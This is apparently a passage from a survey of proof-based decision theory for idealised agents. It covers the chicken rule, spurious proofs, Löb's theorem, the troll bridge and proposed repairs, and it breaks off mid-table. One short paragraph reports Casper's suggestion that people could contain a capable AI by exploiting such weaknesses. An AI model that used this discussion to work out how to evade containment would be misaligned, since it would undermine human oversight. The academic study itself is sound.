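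Suppose every list now starts with infinity. If PA proved A() ≠ 10, the agent would record infinity for the 10. It would then take an action for which it had recorded infinity, even though PA had proved it would not take that action. If PA is sound, it can't prove something false about what the agent does, so the agent records only correct utilities. This is another form of the chicken rule. If there is a highest possible payoff, starting every list with that payoff also works.

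Benson-Tilsen proves that no other choice of first candidates guarantees the best result when the payoffs are not known in advance. Suppose some list starts with less than the highest possible payoff, and consider the action whose first candidate is lowest. If another action's actual payoff is higher than that candidate, the Löb argument applies, and the agent never takes the action with the lowest first candidate, whatever its actual payoff.

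The theorem covers only agents of this kind, which can find out everything PA proves. Benson-Tilsen regards it as a small piece of evidence that such agents can't avoid severely limiting their self-knowledge, and as a reason to study agents that don't know all the consequences of their beliefs. He also doubts that the rule carries over easily to probabilities. The obvious counterpart is for the agent to immediately take any action to which it assigns probability 0. In one framework for assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences, this may only force the probability up to an infinitesimal, which is above zero but smaller than every positive real number.

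### A search that has to stop

An agent without an oracle can only search a finite number of proofs. PA does prove which action such an agent takes, so the rule can only ensure that every such proof is too long for the agent to find before it acts.

Nesov works out how long the agent must search for proofs about its own action. Let L be the length of the longest sensible proof the agent needs, such as the proof of A()=10 → U()=10. An agent that tries short proofs first finds all the sensible ones within some number of steps, N. If it also found a spurious proof in those N steps, say of A()=10 → U()=0, combining the two would give a proof of A() ≠ 10 only a little longer than 2L. So the agent first searches for a larger number of steps, M, enough to cover all proofs of that length, and acts against any proof it finds about its own action. If the theory is sound, this search finds no such proof,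 so the first N steps contain no spurious proof either.

The programmer has to know L to choose M. A reader suggested that this might be circular, because M is part of the agent's code, so raising M could make proofs about the agent longer and raise L. This doesn't happen in Newcomb's problem or the five-and-ten problem, because the sensible proofs never examine the code of A(). Nesov accepted that it could happen in other problems. The programmer would then need an upper bound on L that still holds once M is in the code.

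Slepnev's *A model of UDT without proof limits* has the agent find L for itself:

1. Search until there is a proof of some A()=a → U()=u for every action a. Let L be the length of the longest of these proofs.
2. Search all proofs up to length 10^L for a proof of A() ≠ a, for any a. If there is one, return that a.
3. Otherwise return the action with the highest u found in the first step.

Suppose the agent facing the two bills finds a spurious proof of A()=10 → U()=0 in the first step. A proof has to state its conclusion, so L is probably greater than the length of the code of U(). A length of 10^L is then easily long enough for the proof that taking the 10 pays 10, and for the resulting proof of A() ≠ 10. The agent would respond to this last proof by taking the 10, which can't happen if the theory is sound.

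One reader asked why the limit has to grow so fast, since L+1 seemed enough. Slepnev agreed that L+1 should work in practice and said the larger limit mainly makes it easier to prove things about the agent. Another participant added that with L+1, a rival proof might be only ten symbols longer than the one the agent used, which is too small a difference to be a reason to trust the shorter proof. The search in the second step ensures that any rival proof is far longer.

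The method fails if a spurious proof is exponentially shorter than the sensible one. Slepnev thought someone could probably construct a universe where this happens, but had not found one. One ingredient would be the long computation he added to U() in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*.

### The worlds in which the agent takes the other bill

An agent with the chicken rule takes the 10, so A()=5 is false, and A()=5 → U()=1000 is still vacuously true, like any material conditional with a false antecedent. But PA no longer proves the conditional, and we can see why by looking at other structures that satisfy PA's axioms.

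A model of PA is a collection of objects, with a zero, a successor, addition and multiplication, in which all the axioms of PA hold. The ordinary natural numbers are the standard model, and "true" means true in the standard model unless otherwise stated. A nonstandard model contains a copy of the ordinary numbers plus extra elements, each larger than every ordinary number. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that PA proves a sentence exactly when the sentence holds in every model of PA.

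Since PA doesn't prove its own consistency, it has a model in which "PA is inconsistent" holds. Some element of that model satisfies the arithmetical definition of "encodes a proof of 0=1". No ordinary number satisfies it, so this element must be one of the model's extra, nonstandard elements. The "proof" it encodes has nonstandard length, so nobody could write it down, and it isn't evidence of what PA really proves.

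PA therefore proves A()=5 → U()=u exactly when U() returns u in every model in which the agent takes the 5. If PA proved A() ≠ 5, there would be no such models, and PA would prove the conditional for every u. The chicken rule ensures that at least one model exists for each action:

| | ordinary numbers | models in which A()=5 | does PA prove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A()=5 → U()=5 | true, vacuously | true, both parts true | yes |
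| A()=5 → U()=1000 | true, vacuously | false | no |

These models serve as the agent's hypothetical worlds. Soares and Fallenstein call a counterfactual with a logically impossible premise a "counterpossible", and they discuss proof search as one way to make sense of counterpossibles. Here, it is logically impossible for the agent to take the 5, because its code determines that it takes the 10.

Fallenstein noticed that the agent takes the 5 only in models that contain a "proof" that it doesn't take the 5. The agent has the same code in every model, so if it takes the 5, either the first loop returned 5 or the comparison of utilities favoured it. The real proofs that the 5 pays 5 and the 10 pays 10 exist in every model, so the comparison could favour the 5 only if the model also contained a "proof" of a conflicting conditional. The model would then contain a "proof" that the agent doesn't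 take one of the bills, and the first loop would have acted on it before the agent compared anything. So the first loop must have returned 5, which it does only if there is a "proof" that the agent doesn't take the 5.

When this agent works out what would happen if it took the 5, it therefore considers only worlds in which PA has "proved" that it won't. This is harmless in the five-and-ten problem, because U() depends only on which bill the agent takes, not on why it takes it.

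### When the payoff depends on the proof

Fallenstein's example of harm is a variant of the five-and-ten problem. In dollars, it looks like this:

```
U():
    if A() = 5: return 5
    if A() = 10 and PA proves A() ≠ 10: return 0
    if A() = 10: return 10
```

If PA is sound, the second line never applies, because PA can't prove that the agent leaves the 10 if the agent in fact takes it. The agent with the chicken rule gets 5 dollars, while a program that simply returns 10 gets 10.

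Let C be the sentence A()=10 → □(A() ≠ 10), which means that the agent takes the 10 only if PA proves that it doesn't. PA can carry out the following argument for □C → C:

1. Assume □C. By the code of U(), PA then proves A()=10 → U()=0.
2. Suppose that the agent takes the 10. If the first loop returned it, PA proves A() ≠ 10, as C requires.
3. If the agent took the 10 after comparing utilities, PA proves a utility of at least 5 for it, because the 5 pays 5.
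4. In that case PA proves two different utilities for the 10, so again it proves A() ≠ 10.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves C, and so it proves A()=10 → U()=0. The agent compares 0 with 5 and takes the 5. The conditional about the 10 is vacuously true, and it also holds in every model in which the agent takes the 10, since all of those contain the "proof" that triggers the penalty. But it is a poor guide to what the agent would get by taking the 10.

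This doesn't contradict the proof that the rule works. That proof shows that the agent can prove at most one utility for each action, and it guarantees the sensible utility only where PA can prove it. Here PA can't prove A()=10 → U()=10. The agent's proofs also don't reveal the problem, since it finds exactly one utility for each action. Fallenstein contrasts this with a universe that rewards one action if PA is consistent and the other if it isn't. In that universe the agent proves nothing about the utility of either action, so there is no reason to expect it to choose well.

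Fallenstein's own agent has no explicit chicken rule. It looks for a proof that some action brings the best outcome, then the second best, and so on, and it acts on the first proof it finds. This search has much the same effect as a chicken rule, because a proof that the agent won't take an action is also a proof that the action would bring the best outcome.

In Fallenstein's universe, the agent would have done better by taking the other action. That is not true of a universe that runs a copy of a particular agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Someone could design such a universe to defeat any agent, but the agent would lose whichever action it took, so its choice would not be at fault. The argument about Fallenstein's universe fails for an agent whose proofs are in a stronger theory than the one U() consults, although someone could write a matching U() for the stronger theory.

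*A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* describes a simpler universe in which action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, while action 2 pays 5. The agent takes action 1 only if PA proves that doing so pays 10. Suppose that it does take action 1. Then PA proves A()=1 → U()=10, and PA can also prove that this proof exists, so it proves A()=1. It follows that PA proves U()=10, and therefore its own consistency, which by Gödel's theorem only an inconsistent theory can do. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves A()=1 → U()=0. The agent takes action 2 and gets 5, although PA is consistent. (The troll bridge, a better-known problem, has a similar structure.)

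This example counts against a natural way of using proof length to separate sensible conditionals from silly ones, as some readers of Slepnev's post had hoped to do. PA proves that action 1 yields 0 and has no proof that it yields anything else, so the conditional would count as sensible, yet it does not describe what taking action 1 would really yield.

### Agents as formulas

An agent with an oracle isn't a program that anyone can run, so nothing is lost by writing it as a formula of arithmetic. *From halting oracles to modal logic* shows how to do this. Suppose U() returns 10 if the agent takes action 1 and 5 otherwise, and the agent takes action 1 exactly when PA proves A()=1 → U()=10. Write a for the sentence A()=1 and u for the sentence U()=10. The two programs then become two equivalences:

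- u ↔ a, from the code of U()
- a ↔ □(a → u), from the code of A()

Substituting the first into the second gives a ↔ □(a → a). PA proves a → a, so the right-hand side is true, and the agent takes action 1.

The same method works for more complicated agents. Provability logic, which studies how □ behaves, has a fixed-point theorem for sentences defined in terms of themselves, as a is here. If such a sentence appears in its own definition only inside boxes, it is equivalent to one that doesn't refer to itself. An ordinary computer can find that equivalent sentence and check whether it is true, so it can work out what the agent does without an oracle.

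For a choice between two actions, C and D, one can use the diagonal lemma to define an agent directly by four clauses, of which the first that applies decides its action:

1. If PA proves that the agent takes C, it takes D.
2. If PA proves that the agent takes D, it takes C.
3. If PA proves that C pays one amount and D pays a smaller one, it takes C.
4. Otherwise it takes D.

If PA plus the axiom "PA is consistent" is consistent, the first two clauses never apply. The agent then chooses well in simple problems. When each action has a fixed payoff, it takes C exactly when C has the higher payoff. Like Demski and Garrabrant's program, it takes one action by default and needs a proof to take the other. In this agent, however, a spurious proof in favour of the other action would trigger one of the first two clauses.

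The agent also cooperates with a copy of itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma. This holds whether cooperating is labelled C or D, though each case needs its own proof because the agent's clauses treat the two actions differently. PA can't prove that the agent cooperates, but it can prove that if one copy cooperates, so does the other. Nesov suggests that controlling an event may mean being unable to predict it outright but able to predict it after assuming an action of one's own.

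A very small difference between the two players can destroy the cooperation. Suppose two of Slepnev's agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma and differ only in the order in which their first loops check the actions, with the first agent starting with defection and the second with cooperation. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 5, the highest payoff in the game, and the cooperator gets 0, the lowest.

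In a model where PA is inconsistent, every sentence has a "proof", so each agent returns the first action it checks. The first agent defects and gets 5, while the second cooperates and gets 0. Anything PA proves must hold in this model, so the only utility PA could prove is 5 for the first agent's defection and 0 for the second agent's cooperation. The second agent therefore never cooperates, since defection always gives it more than 0. If the first agent had a proven utility for each action, it would defect and expect 5. Because PA is sound, it would actually get 5, which would require the second agent to cooperate. So the first agent lacks a proof for at least one action, and it gives up.

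The order of the checks matters because it determines what the agent does in the models where PA is inconsistent, even though none of the checks finds a proof in the real run. Two identical agents avoid the problem because they do the same thing in every model. Slepnev claimed his result only for identical players, and he told a reader that he had no good solution for others.

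## The troll bridge: a good action refused because of a proof

The chicken rule keeps an agent from acting on spurious proofs, but Löb's theorem can still turn the agent away from the better action. The best-known case is the troll bridge, which Demski set out in *Troll Bridge* (2019) and credits to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to get across a river. A troll under the bridge will blow it up if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, such as unsound logic, and otherwise does nothing. The agent can also wade through the stream, which is worse than a safe crossing and better than an explosion. The world program is:

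```
U():
    if A() = cross and PA is inconsistent: return -10
    if A() = cross: return 10
    otherwise: return 0
```

"PA is inconsistent" stands for the arithmetical sentence □(0=1). If PA is sound, that sentence is false and the troll never acts. A program that simply returned "cross" would then get 10, but an agent with the chicken rule can get 0.

### The derivation

Take Slepnev's agent with a halting oracle, and suppose that its first loop checks crossing before wading. Let C be the sentence A()=cross → U()=−10. PA can carry out this argument:

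1. Assume □C. PA also proves A()=wade → U()=0, from the code of U().
2. Suppose that the agent crosses. Either the chicken rule made it cross, or crossing won the comparison of utilities.
3. Crossing can't have won. The agent compares utilities only if PA refutes neither action, and in that case PA proves just one utility for each: −10 for crossing and 0 for wading.
4. So the chicken rule made it cross, which means that PA proves A() ≠ cross.
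5. PA can prove that this proof exists, and that the agent crosses if it exists. So PA also proves A()=cross, and PA is inconsistent.
6. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and U() returns −10.
7. □C → C. Lines 2 to 6 derived C from the assumption in line 1.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves C. If PA is sound, the agent's first loop returns nothing. The agent then finds proofs that crossing has utility −10 and wading has utility 0, so it wades.

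Demski's version first assumes that the agent crosses, then applies Löb's theorem under that assumption. A reader objected that this isn't valid in general. One can't infer X → Y from X → (□Y → Y), since X might itself be the sentence □Y → Y. The premise would then be trivial, and the conclusion would be (□Y → Y) → Y, which PA does not prove for every Y. The version above avoids the problem by applying the theorem to the whole conditional C, with no assumption left open.

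### How the proof differs from a spurious one

The agent wades, so A()=cross is false. This makes both C and A()=cross → U()=10 vacuously true, but PA doesn't prove the second.

In the five-and-ten problem, the spurious proof conflicts with what U() returns for taking the 10, so it would trigger the chicken rule. C doesn't conflict with anything PA can prove, because U() returns 10 for crossing only if PA is consistent, and PA can't prove that it is. PA never proves that the agent will wade, so the chicken rule isn't triggered.

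| | five-and-ten, no chicken rule | troll bridge, chicken rule |
|---|---|---|
| what PA proves about the better action | A()=10 → U()=0 | A()=cross → U()=−10 |
| what U() pays for that action | 10 | 10 if PA is consistent, otherwise −10 |
| does PA prove that the agent avoids it? | yes | no |
| models of PA in which the agent takes it | none | some, all with a "proof" that 0=1 |

The last row shows why C can seem reasonable. The bridge does blow up in every nonstandard model where the agent crosses, so C is true in those models, but the ordinary numbers are not one of them. If an agent somehow crossed in the real world and PA were sound, it would get 10. Like the conclusion of a spurious proof, C is true of the real world only because the agent doesn't take the action.

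Limiting the search doesn't make proof length a better guide to which conditionals are sensible. *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* describes a variant in which the agent searches only proofs up to length n. The proof that the risky action fails to pay 10 is roughly log n long. No proof that it pays 10 fits within n, because the agent would have found it and taken the action. A longer proof in PA does show that the risky action pays 10, but only by tracing the agent's run to show that the agent doesn't take the action, which makes the conditional trivially true.

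### How much depends on the agent's code

Line 5 of the derivation requires the agent to check crossing first. An agent that checks wading first crosses only if PA fails to prove A() ≠ wade. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so this agent crosses only if PA is consistent. PA can prove this, so it also proves A()=cross → U()=10. The agent crosses and gets 10, even though it still has the chicken rule and can't prove that PA is consistent.

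One of Demski's readers made a similar objection to the original agent, which wades by default when its search finds no reason to cross. The reader pointed out that the argument fails if the default is to cross. Demski answered that it is worrying if an agent's good sense depends on a default, since nobody could choose the right default in advance for every problem. The troll is supposed to punish crossing for a dumb reason, so he also suggested that, for an agent that crosses by default, it could blow up the bridge whenever the agent reaches the default. He had not checked that variant in detail.

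For the agent that checks wading first, the matching troll blows up the bridge whenever the chicken rule makes the agent cross. Line 4 then leads directly to line 6, and the order of the checks no longer matters. This is again Fallenstein's variant of the five-and-ten problem, in which the 10 pays nothing if PA proves that the agent doesn't take it. The new troll's decision doesn't depend on whether PA is consistent, so the objection that the agent reasons as though it controlled PA's consistency doesn't apply. But the agent still refuses to cross because of a circular argument that an agent would cross only if it had gone wrong.

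### Casper's dilemma

In *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, Casper (2020) combines spurious proofs and the troll bridge into a dilemma. Suppose someone shows an agent a proof, in the agent's own theory, that it will take a certain action. The agent can be disposed to obey such proofs or to defy them, and Casper argues that either disposition leads to trouble.

An agent that obeys proofs about its own actions is easy to mislead. Suppose it checks whether PA proves A()=5, and returns 5 if so. Then □(A()=5) → A()=5 follows from its code. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A()=5, so the agent returns 5. This argument doesn't depend on the payoffs, so it works for any action the agent treats this way. The agent can't treat all its actions this way, because PA would then prove both A()=5 and A()=10. Casper notes that an agent that knows its actions are mutually exclusive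 will obey only the first such proof.

An agent that defies such proofs has something like the chicken rule, and the troll can keep it off the bridge. Demski calls this a catch-22. Dropping the chicken rule to avoid this problem would make the agent vulnerable to spurious proofs again, which he thinks are much more common than troll bridges.

Casper writes more broadly about weaknesses that rarely affect a capable AI system but lead it to obviously bad choices in special situations. He suggests that people might use two of these weaknesses to contain such a system, by steering it with a spurious proof or keeping it from an action with a troll. But he doubts that these two would last if someone built them in.

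The dilemma doesn't cover every agent, because an agent can ignore proofs about its own action instead of obeying or defying them. But ignoring them isn't enough to escape. Demski and Garrabrant's five-and-ten program has no rule about such proofs, yet it still takes the 5 because it acts on proofs about payoffs. The agents covered by Benson-Tilsen's theorem know everything PA proves and need some form of the chicken rule, so they can't ignore proofs about their own actions.

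An agent that defies proofs is vulnerable only under further conditions. One is that the troll must suit the agent's code, as the example of the agent that checks wading first shows. Casper himself states another, that the agent must use the conditionals it believes to work out what would happen if it crossed. Demski (2021), in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, calls this the inferential theory of counterfactuals, which treats "suppose I cross" the same way as learning that one has crossed.

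If an agent forms its expectations about untaken actions in some other way, the derivation breaks at line 3. Even with a proof of C, the agent might still expect crossing to yield 10, and so cross. The troll doesn't blow up the bridge when an agent crosses because crossing looks good, so □C no longer implies C. Löb's theorem then doesn't apply, and there may be no proof of C for the agent to disregard. Demski had not constructed such an agent when he proposed this. He considered a troll that blows up the bridge whenever the agent's expectation differs from what its beliefs imply, but he thought that would change the problem. No agent could cross safely, because the troll would punish any way of deciding that didn't already lead to wading.

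Another reader proposed that the agent stop thinking, or go back to an earlier state of belief, when a line of thought looks dangerous. Demski replied that the agent would need a way to know where to stop. The proof of C is short, so the agent would have to stop early, but its beliefs need time to become good. An agent that finds the proof and then discards it must also avoid working out why it did so.

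So Casper's dilemma applies to agents that know everything PA proves and rate each action by what PA proves about it. Agents that rate actions differently may avoid it.

### Whether refusing is a mistake

Demski thinks it makes sense for an agent that needs proofs to stay off a bridge whose safety depends on the agent's consistency, since the agent can't prove that it is consistent. But he objects to its reasoning, because the agent is certain that crossing would cause an explosion when it ought to be unsure what would happen. It also reasons as though its crossing could make PA inconsistent.

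*A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* traces the refusal to a proof that reasons backwards from effect to cause. The agent takes the risky action only if its proof search succeeds, so the search is the cause and the action is the effect. The proof that the action turns out badly starts from the action and infers that the search must have succeeded. In a causal diagram, one works out an action's effects by cutting the links between the action and its causes, so that supposing the action can change only what comes after it. The inference back to the search is logically valid, but it uses one of the links that this method cuts. The post adds that logic does not yet have a good counterpart to this cutting.

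Demski compares the troll bridge to the smoking lesion, an old example used against evidential decision theory, the view that an agent should take the action it would be happiest to learn it had taken. Smoking is harmless in this example, but a lesion causes both cancer and the urge to smoke. An evidential agent refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. In the troll bridge, the inconsistency of PA plays the role of the lesion, since it would both make the agent cross and make crossing disastrous. As Casper explains, the usual defence of evidential decision theory is that the agent can notice its urge to smoke, and smoking then gives it no further evidence about the lesion. A proof-based agent has no comparable way to notice that PA is consistent. Demski has defended evidential decision theory in other cases, but he says his defences do not work here.

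Several of his readers thought the agent was right. One restated its reasoning in ordinary language: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea and therefore that I am consistent, which only an inconsistent reasoner can prove about itself, so the bridge will blow up. Each step holds for an agent that crosses only if it has proved that crossing is a good idea.

Demski agreed with the restatement but doubted that the reasoning was sane. He imagined a chess player who can force checkmate in four moves by putting the queen in danger. The player reasons that only poor players endanger their queens and that a poor player would get the next moves wrong, so the sacrifice would fail. A player should work out what a move leads to before deciding that only a fool would make it, since otherwise a move can look foolish merely because the player avoids it.

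The reader replied with the example of a player whose skill varies from day to day. If the player's last few moves were poor, the player should be wary of moves that look good to poor players and need skill to follow up. Demski conceded this, and agreed that the agent's reasoning makes sense if the troll bridge is really like this case. But he held that the inference is wrong when the move looks foolish only because of the blunders it is supposed to predict. He could imagine deciding that the proof-based agent's reasoning was of the sensible kind, since an agent that can't prove the bridge safe already has reason to think that it would cross only if something had gone wrong.

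The readers also disputed whether the agent treats PA's consistency as something it controls. One described a man who jumps off a roof only if he can falsely prove that jumping is wise, and asked whether he chooses whether to be insane by choosing whether to jump. Demski answered that the agent needs no opinion about control. It chooses by looking at what each action implies, so it behaves as though it controlled those implications.

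Another reader argued that a rolling ball does, in a sense, control whether PA is consistent, because PA would be inconsistent if the ball both stopped and kept rolling. The reader added that anyone who finds this silly is relying on a belief that PA is consistent, which the agent doesn't have. Demski replied that PA proves that no sentence and its negation both hold, so an agent using PA can be sure that the ball won't do both. The agent lacks only the statement that no number encodes a proof of 0=1, which is the one the troll checks.

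Another comment explains why both sides can seem right. Someone who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should expect an explosion, because the agent would do this only if its theory were inconsistent, so C is a correct forecast for that observer. But the agent is deciding whether to cross, and the commenter argued that it should consider only what crossing would cause. Demski agreed. Defenders of proof-based decision theory have told him that the agent is right to think it controls PA's consistency here, and that the problem is therefore unfair. Demski's verdict on the theory depends almost entirely on whether that belief is unreasonable.

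Studying the proof-based agent can't settle the dispute, because that agent can't weigh a small risk against a large gain. It might stay off the bridge even without a proof of C. Demski therefore came to base his argument on agents that reason with probabilities.

### Agents that reason with probabilities

One would expect an agent that weighs risks to cross if it thinks the troll is unlikely to act. Demski's agent assigns probability 0 to anything its theory refutes. Its chicken rule makes it cross if it assigns probability 0 to crossing, and wade if it assigns probability 0 to wading. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected utility, and wades if the two utilities are equal. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because it assigned probability 0 to crossing.

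Suppose the agent's theory proves C and the agent crosses anyway. The agent is certain of C, so if it had given crossing any positive probability, it would have expected −10 from crossing and waded. It must therefore have crossed because it gave crossing probability 0, and in that case the troll blows up the bridge. So □C implies C, and by Löb's theorem the theory proves C. The agent therefore expects −10 from crossing and wades.

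The size of the loss makes no difference. If the explosion meant a loss of only 0.000001, an agent weighing the risk in the ordinary way would cross unless it was about 99.99999 percent sure of an explosion. Demski's agent still refuses, because the proof makes it certain that crossing would set off the explosion, however unlikely that would otherwise have seemed to it. This refusal is harder to excuse as caution, because the agent could have crossed as a calculated risk and got 10. Changing the rule for ties doesn't help, because the troll can also blow up the bridge if the agent crosses because of a tie.

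The argument so far assumes an agent that knows every consequence of its theory. A reader suggested that a more limited agent would cross, since it needs only a favourable expectation, such as a rule of thumb that crossing is safe 99 percent of the time. Demski replied that such an agent would still become certain of C once it found a proof. The reader later sharpened the objection. If □C means that a proof exists, a limited agent may not have seen it, and so may cross for a good reason. If □C means that the agent's own search finds a proof, the search covers only finitely many proofs, and the ordinary form of Löb's theorem doesn't apply. Demski pointed to Critch's bounded version of the theorem, which could apply if the search is large enough. He granted that it needs further assumptions, and he did not write out the bounded argument.

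An agent that sometimes crosses at random can't learn that the bridge is safe, because the corresponding troll punishes crossing for any reason other than that crossing is a good idea, and this includes crossing at random. Demski regards random exploration as a relative of the chicken rule. An agent can take an action when it has proved that it won't, when it gives the action probability 0, when it gives it a probability below some small threshold, or at random with a small probability. Each of these gives the agent some basis for judging the action. With the new troll, if the agent can prove that crossing yields −10 on some round, it crosses on that round only by exploring or by the chicken rule. The bridge blows up in both cases, so the agent can again prove by Löb's theorem that crossing yields −10.

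Demski claims the same result for an exploring agent that uses logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences and improving them over time. Such an agent might cross successfully for a long time, collecting 10 each time, then find the proof and stop. He omits the derivation, so this claim has less support than the result for agents that know every consequence of their theory.

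An agent that learns only from rewards, without any logical reasoning, can also fail to cross, but whether it does depends on its starting beliefs. If it initially expects a high enough reward from crossing, it crosses from the beginning, gets 10 each time, and keeps crossing. Otherwise, if the troll punishes its exploratory crossings, it may never learn to cross. The agent that finds the proof refuses to cross regardless of its starting beliefs.

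A stricter troll could also punish the agent for crossing without a record of safe crossings. No agent could then build up such a record. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski excludes this case too, because refusing is not evidence of bad reasoning when the agent has no way to succeed. He counts a problem as a real troll bridge only if the agent refuses regardless of its starting beliefs and it still seems that the agent could just cross safely.

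## Repairs that change the conditional, the logic or the evidence

An agent with the chicken rule still rates each action by what PA proves about it, which leaves it vulnerable to the troll bridge problem. Other repairs change how the agent rates actions by replacing the conditional A()=a → U()=u with another sentence, weakening the logic until Löb's theorem fails, or using estimates learned from experience instead of proofs. Most of them get the agent to take the 10 in the five-and-ten problem, but each has drawbacks in other problems.

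### Reasoning about an altered copy

A spurious proof needs a conditional that becomes true when the agent avoids an action. *A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals*, a forum post, does without the conditional. U becomes a function that takes an agent as its input. An operator called CounterfactuallyDoing builds a copy of the agent that returns a chosen action at the decision in question and runs the agent's usual code everywhere else. The agent compares what U pays to two such copies. With one decision to make, the programs are:

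```
A(self):
    spend a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form
        U(CounterfactuallyDoing(self, 5)) = x
        and U(CounterfactuallyDoing(self, 10)) = y
    if the search finds a proof with x > y: return 5
    otherwise: return 10

U(agent):
    return whatever agent(agent) returns
```

Let R be the sentence "U pays 5 to the copy fixed at 5, and 0 to the copy fixed at 10". A proof of R would still make the agent return 5, but returning 5 would not make R true, because the copy fixed at 10 returns 10 whatever the agent does, and U pays it 10. PA proves this in a few steps, so if PA is consistent, it proves neither R nor any other sentence of this form in which U pays more to the copy fixed at 5, and the agent takes the 10. Löb's theorem still holds, but PA can no longer prove its premise, □R → R.

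The copy's choice is fixed at one decision only. In another game from the post, an agent chooses twice and wins a prize only if the two choices match. When the agent considers 10 for its first choice, it imagines a copy whose first choice is fixed at 10 but which still reasons about the second, so the copy can work out that it should choose 10 again. The author expected the agent to behave sensibly with almost any order of proof search, but had not tried it in a theorem prover.

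*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* proposes nearly the same repair, with a counter that gives each decision its own number. A commenter explained that it works because the theory used to evaluate the copies doesn't have the agent's source code as an axiom, and added that this brings back a "cartesian barrier" between the decision process and everything else, much like the boundary around AIXI.

A reader of the first post objected that CounterfactuallyDoing is basically causal decision theory. It sets the action directly and leaves the rest of the world unchanged. This is a problem if another program in the world also runs the agent's code, because setting the action doesn't change what that program does.

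Garrabrant describes such a case in the comments on Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), a blog version of part of their survey. The agent has a twin with the same source code. Each chooses between 5 and 10, and a checker pays both of them nothing if they choose differently. Garrabrant was answering another proposal, but the case also defeats the altered copies. Suppose U runs the twin on the agent's original code. PA then proves each of these:

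1. □R → the agent returns 5. This follows from the agent's code.
2. If the agent returns 5, so does the twin, because the two run the same code.
3. If the twin returns 5, then R is true. The copy fixed at 5 matches the twin and gets 5, while the copy fixed at 10 doesn't match and gets 0.
4. □R → R. This follows from lines 1 to 3.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves R, and both twins take the 5. R is not vacuously true, since a copy that took the 10 alone would get nothing. But the twins could have had 10 each. An agent that uses the ordinary conditional and the chicken rule takes the 10, because PA proves that if the agent takes the 10, so does its twin.

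The post's author noticed a similar loss in the Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that read each other's code. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) designed a program called PrudentBot, which defects against an opponent that cooperates unconditionally. When our agent considers cooperating with such a program, it models the program reading a copy of the agent that is fixed to cooperate. That copy looks like an unconditional cooperator, so the program defects. The agent therefore expects defection whatever it does, and it defects too. The author accepts this result because the repair deliberately ignores any difference between reliably making a choice and committing to it in advance.

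In reply to the causal objection, the author also said that the aim was only to make very simple decisions work, and that an extension might express updateless decision theory. But the difficulty begins before the agent reasons. Demski and Garrabrant point out that anyone who can put a different agent into a problem has already divided the world into an agent and a world with a place for it, which is most of the work. Whoever writes U(agent) has to decide which parts of the world respond to the input and which run fixed code, and Slepnev's agent was supposed to work this out by searching for proofs.

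### Proving that a goal is reached

Fallenstein's *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, a note from a December 2013 MIRI workshop, keeps the material conditional but requires the agent to prove less. The agent takes an action a only if it has found a proof of A()=a → G, where G is the statement that some goal is achieved. It needs no proof about any other action. This rule comes from work by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff on agents that build successors.

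Let G be U() ≥ 7 in the five-and-ten problem. PA proves A()=10 → U() ≥ 7 from the code of U(), and the agent takes the 10. If PA is sound, the agent can't find a proof of A()=5 → U() ≥ 7 first, because it would then take the 5 and receive 5, making the proven sentence false. PA does prove that sentence by retracing the run, since it is vacuously true when the agent takes the 10, but the proof comes too late to affect the choice.

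The same reasoning applies in every problem. The agent acts only on a conditional about the action it then takes, so the first part of the conditional is true and the conditional can't be vacuously true. If PA is sound, the agent reaches its goal whenever it acts.

But the agent cannot rank its options. If the goal is U() ≥ 5, both bills qualify, and the agent takes whichever one it finds a proof for first. If the goal is U() ≥ 11, it finds no usable proof and takes neither bill. Someone has to choose a threshold between 5 and 10, which requires knowing roughly what the bills are worth. The agent also doesn't cross the troll bridge under this rule, since PA can't prove that crossing is safe.

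Fallenstein suggests that ranking can matter in practice, even though realistic agents usually can't find the best action, let alone prove that it is the best. A realistic agent may well be what Fallenstein calls a meliorizer, which has a fallback action and abandons it only for something provably better. To compare the two actions, a meliorizer needs a proof about the fallback, which is the action it won't take if it acts on the proof. This exposes it to the five-and-ten problem. If its fallback is the 10, it can take the 5 because of a spurious proof. Demski and Garrabrant's five-and-ten program is such a meliorizer.

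A commenter on *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* suggested a rule that restores the ranking. For each action, the agent finds the highest u for which the theory proves A()=a → U() ≥ u, then takes the action with the highest bound. A spurious proof that taking the 10 yields 0 would add only the bound U() ≥ 0, which doesn't displace the sensible bound U() ≥ 10. So false information can raise an action's rating but never lower it. If it raised the 5's rating above the 10's, the agent would take the 5 and the proven bound would be false. The rule is close to Benson-Tilsen's agent that starts every list with the highest payoff, and it works for the same reason as the chicken rule.

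### Giving up introspection

The proof of Löb's theorem uses all three derivability conditions, so it fails in a logic that lacks one of them. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, applies this to logics of knowledge and belief, where the box means "the agent knows" or "the agent believes" instead of "PA proves". Under the first condition, the agent believes every theorem of the logic. Under the second, if it believes P and believes that P implies Q, it also believes Q. Under the third, called positive introspection or axiom 4, if it believes P, it believes that it believes P.

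The standard logics of this kind also include principles that PA lacks. S4 and S5 have the axiom "if I know P, then P" for every P. KD45, a common logic of belief, includes the principle that the agent never believes a contradiction. All three have positive introspection, so Löb's theorem follows if the agent can reason about self-referential sentences. By Löb's theorem, the agent then knows every sentence, true or false, in S4 and S5, and believes a contradiction in KD45.

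Ahrenbach proposes two replacements, LSED^R and LSED^S. Both give up the third condition, for knowledge and for belief, and keep the other two. They also leave out negative introspection, the principle that an agent that doesn't know or believe something is aware of this, because it would bring positive introspection back. The two logics differ in how they restrict belief:

| | an agent that believes P | positive introspection |
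|---|---|---|
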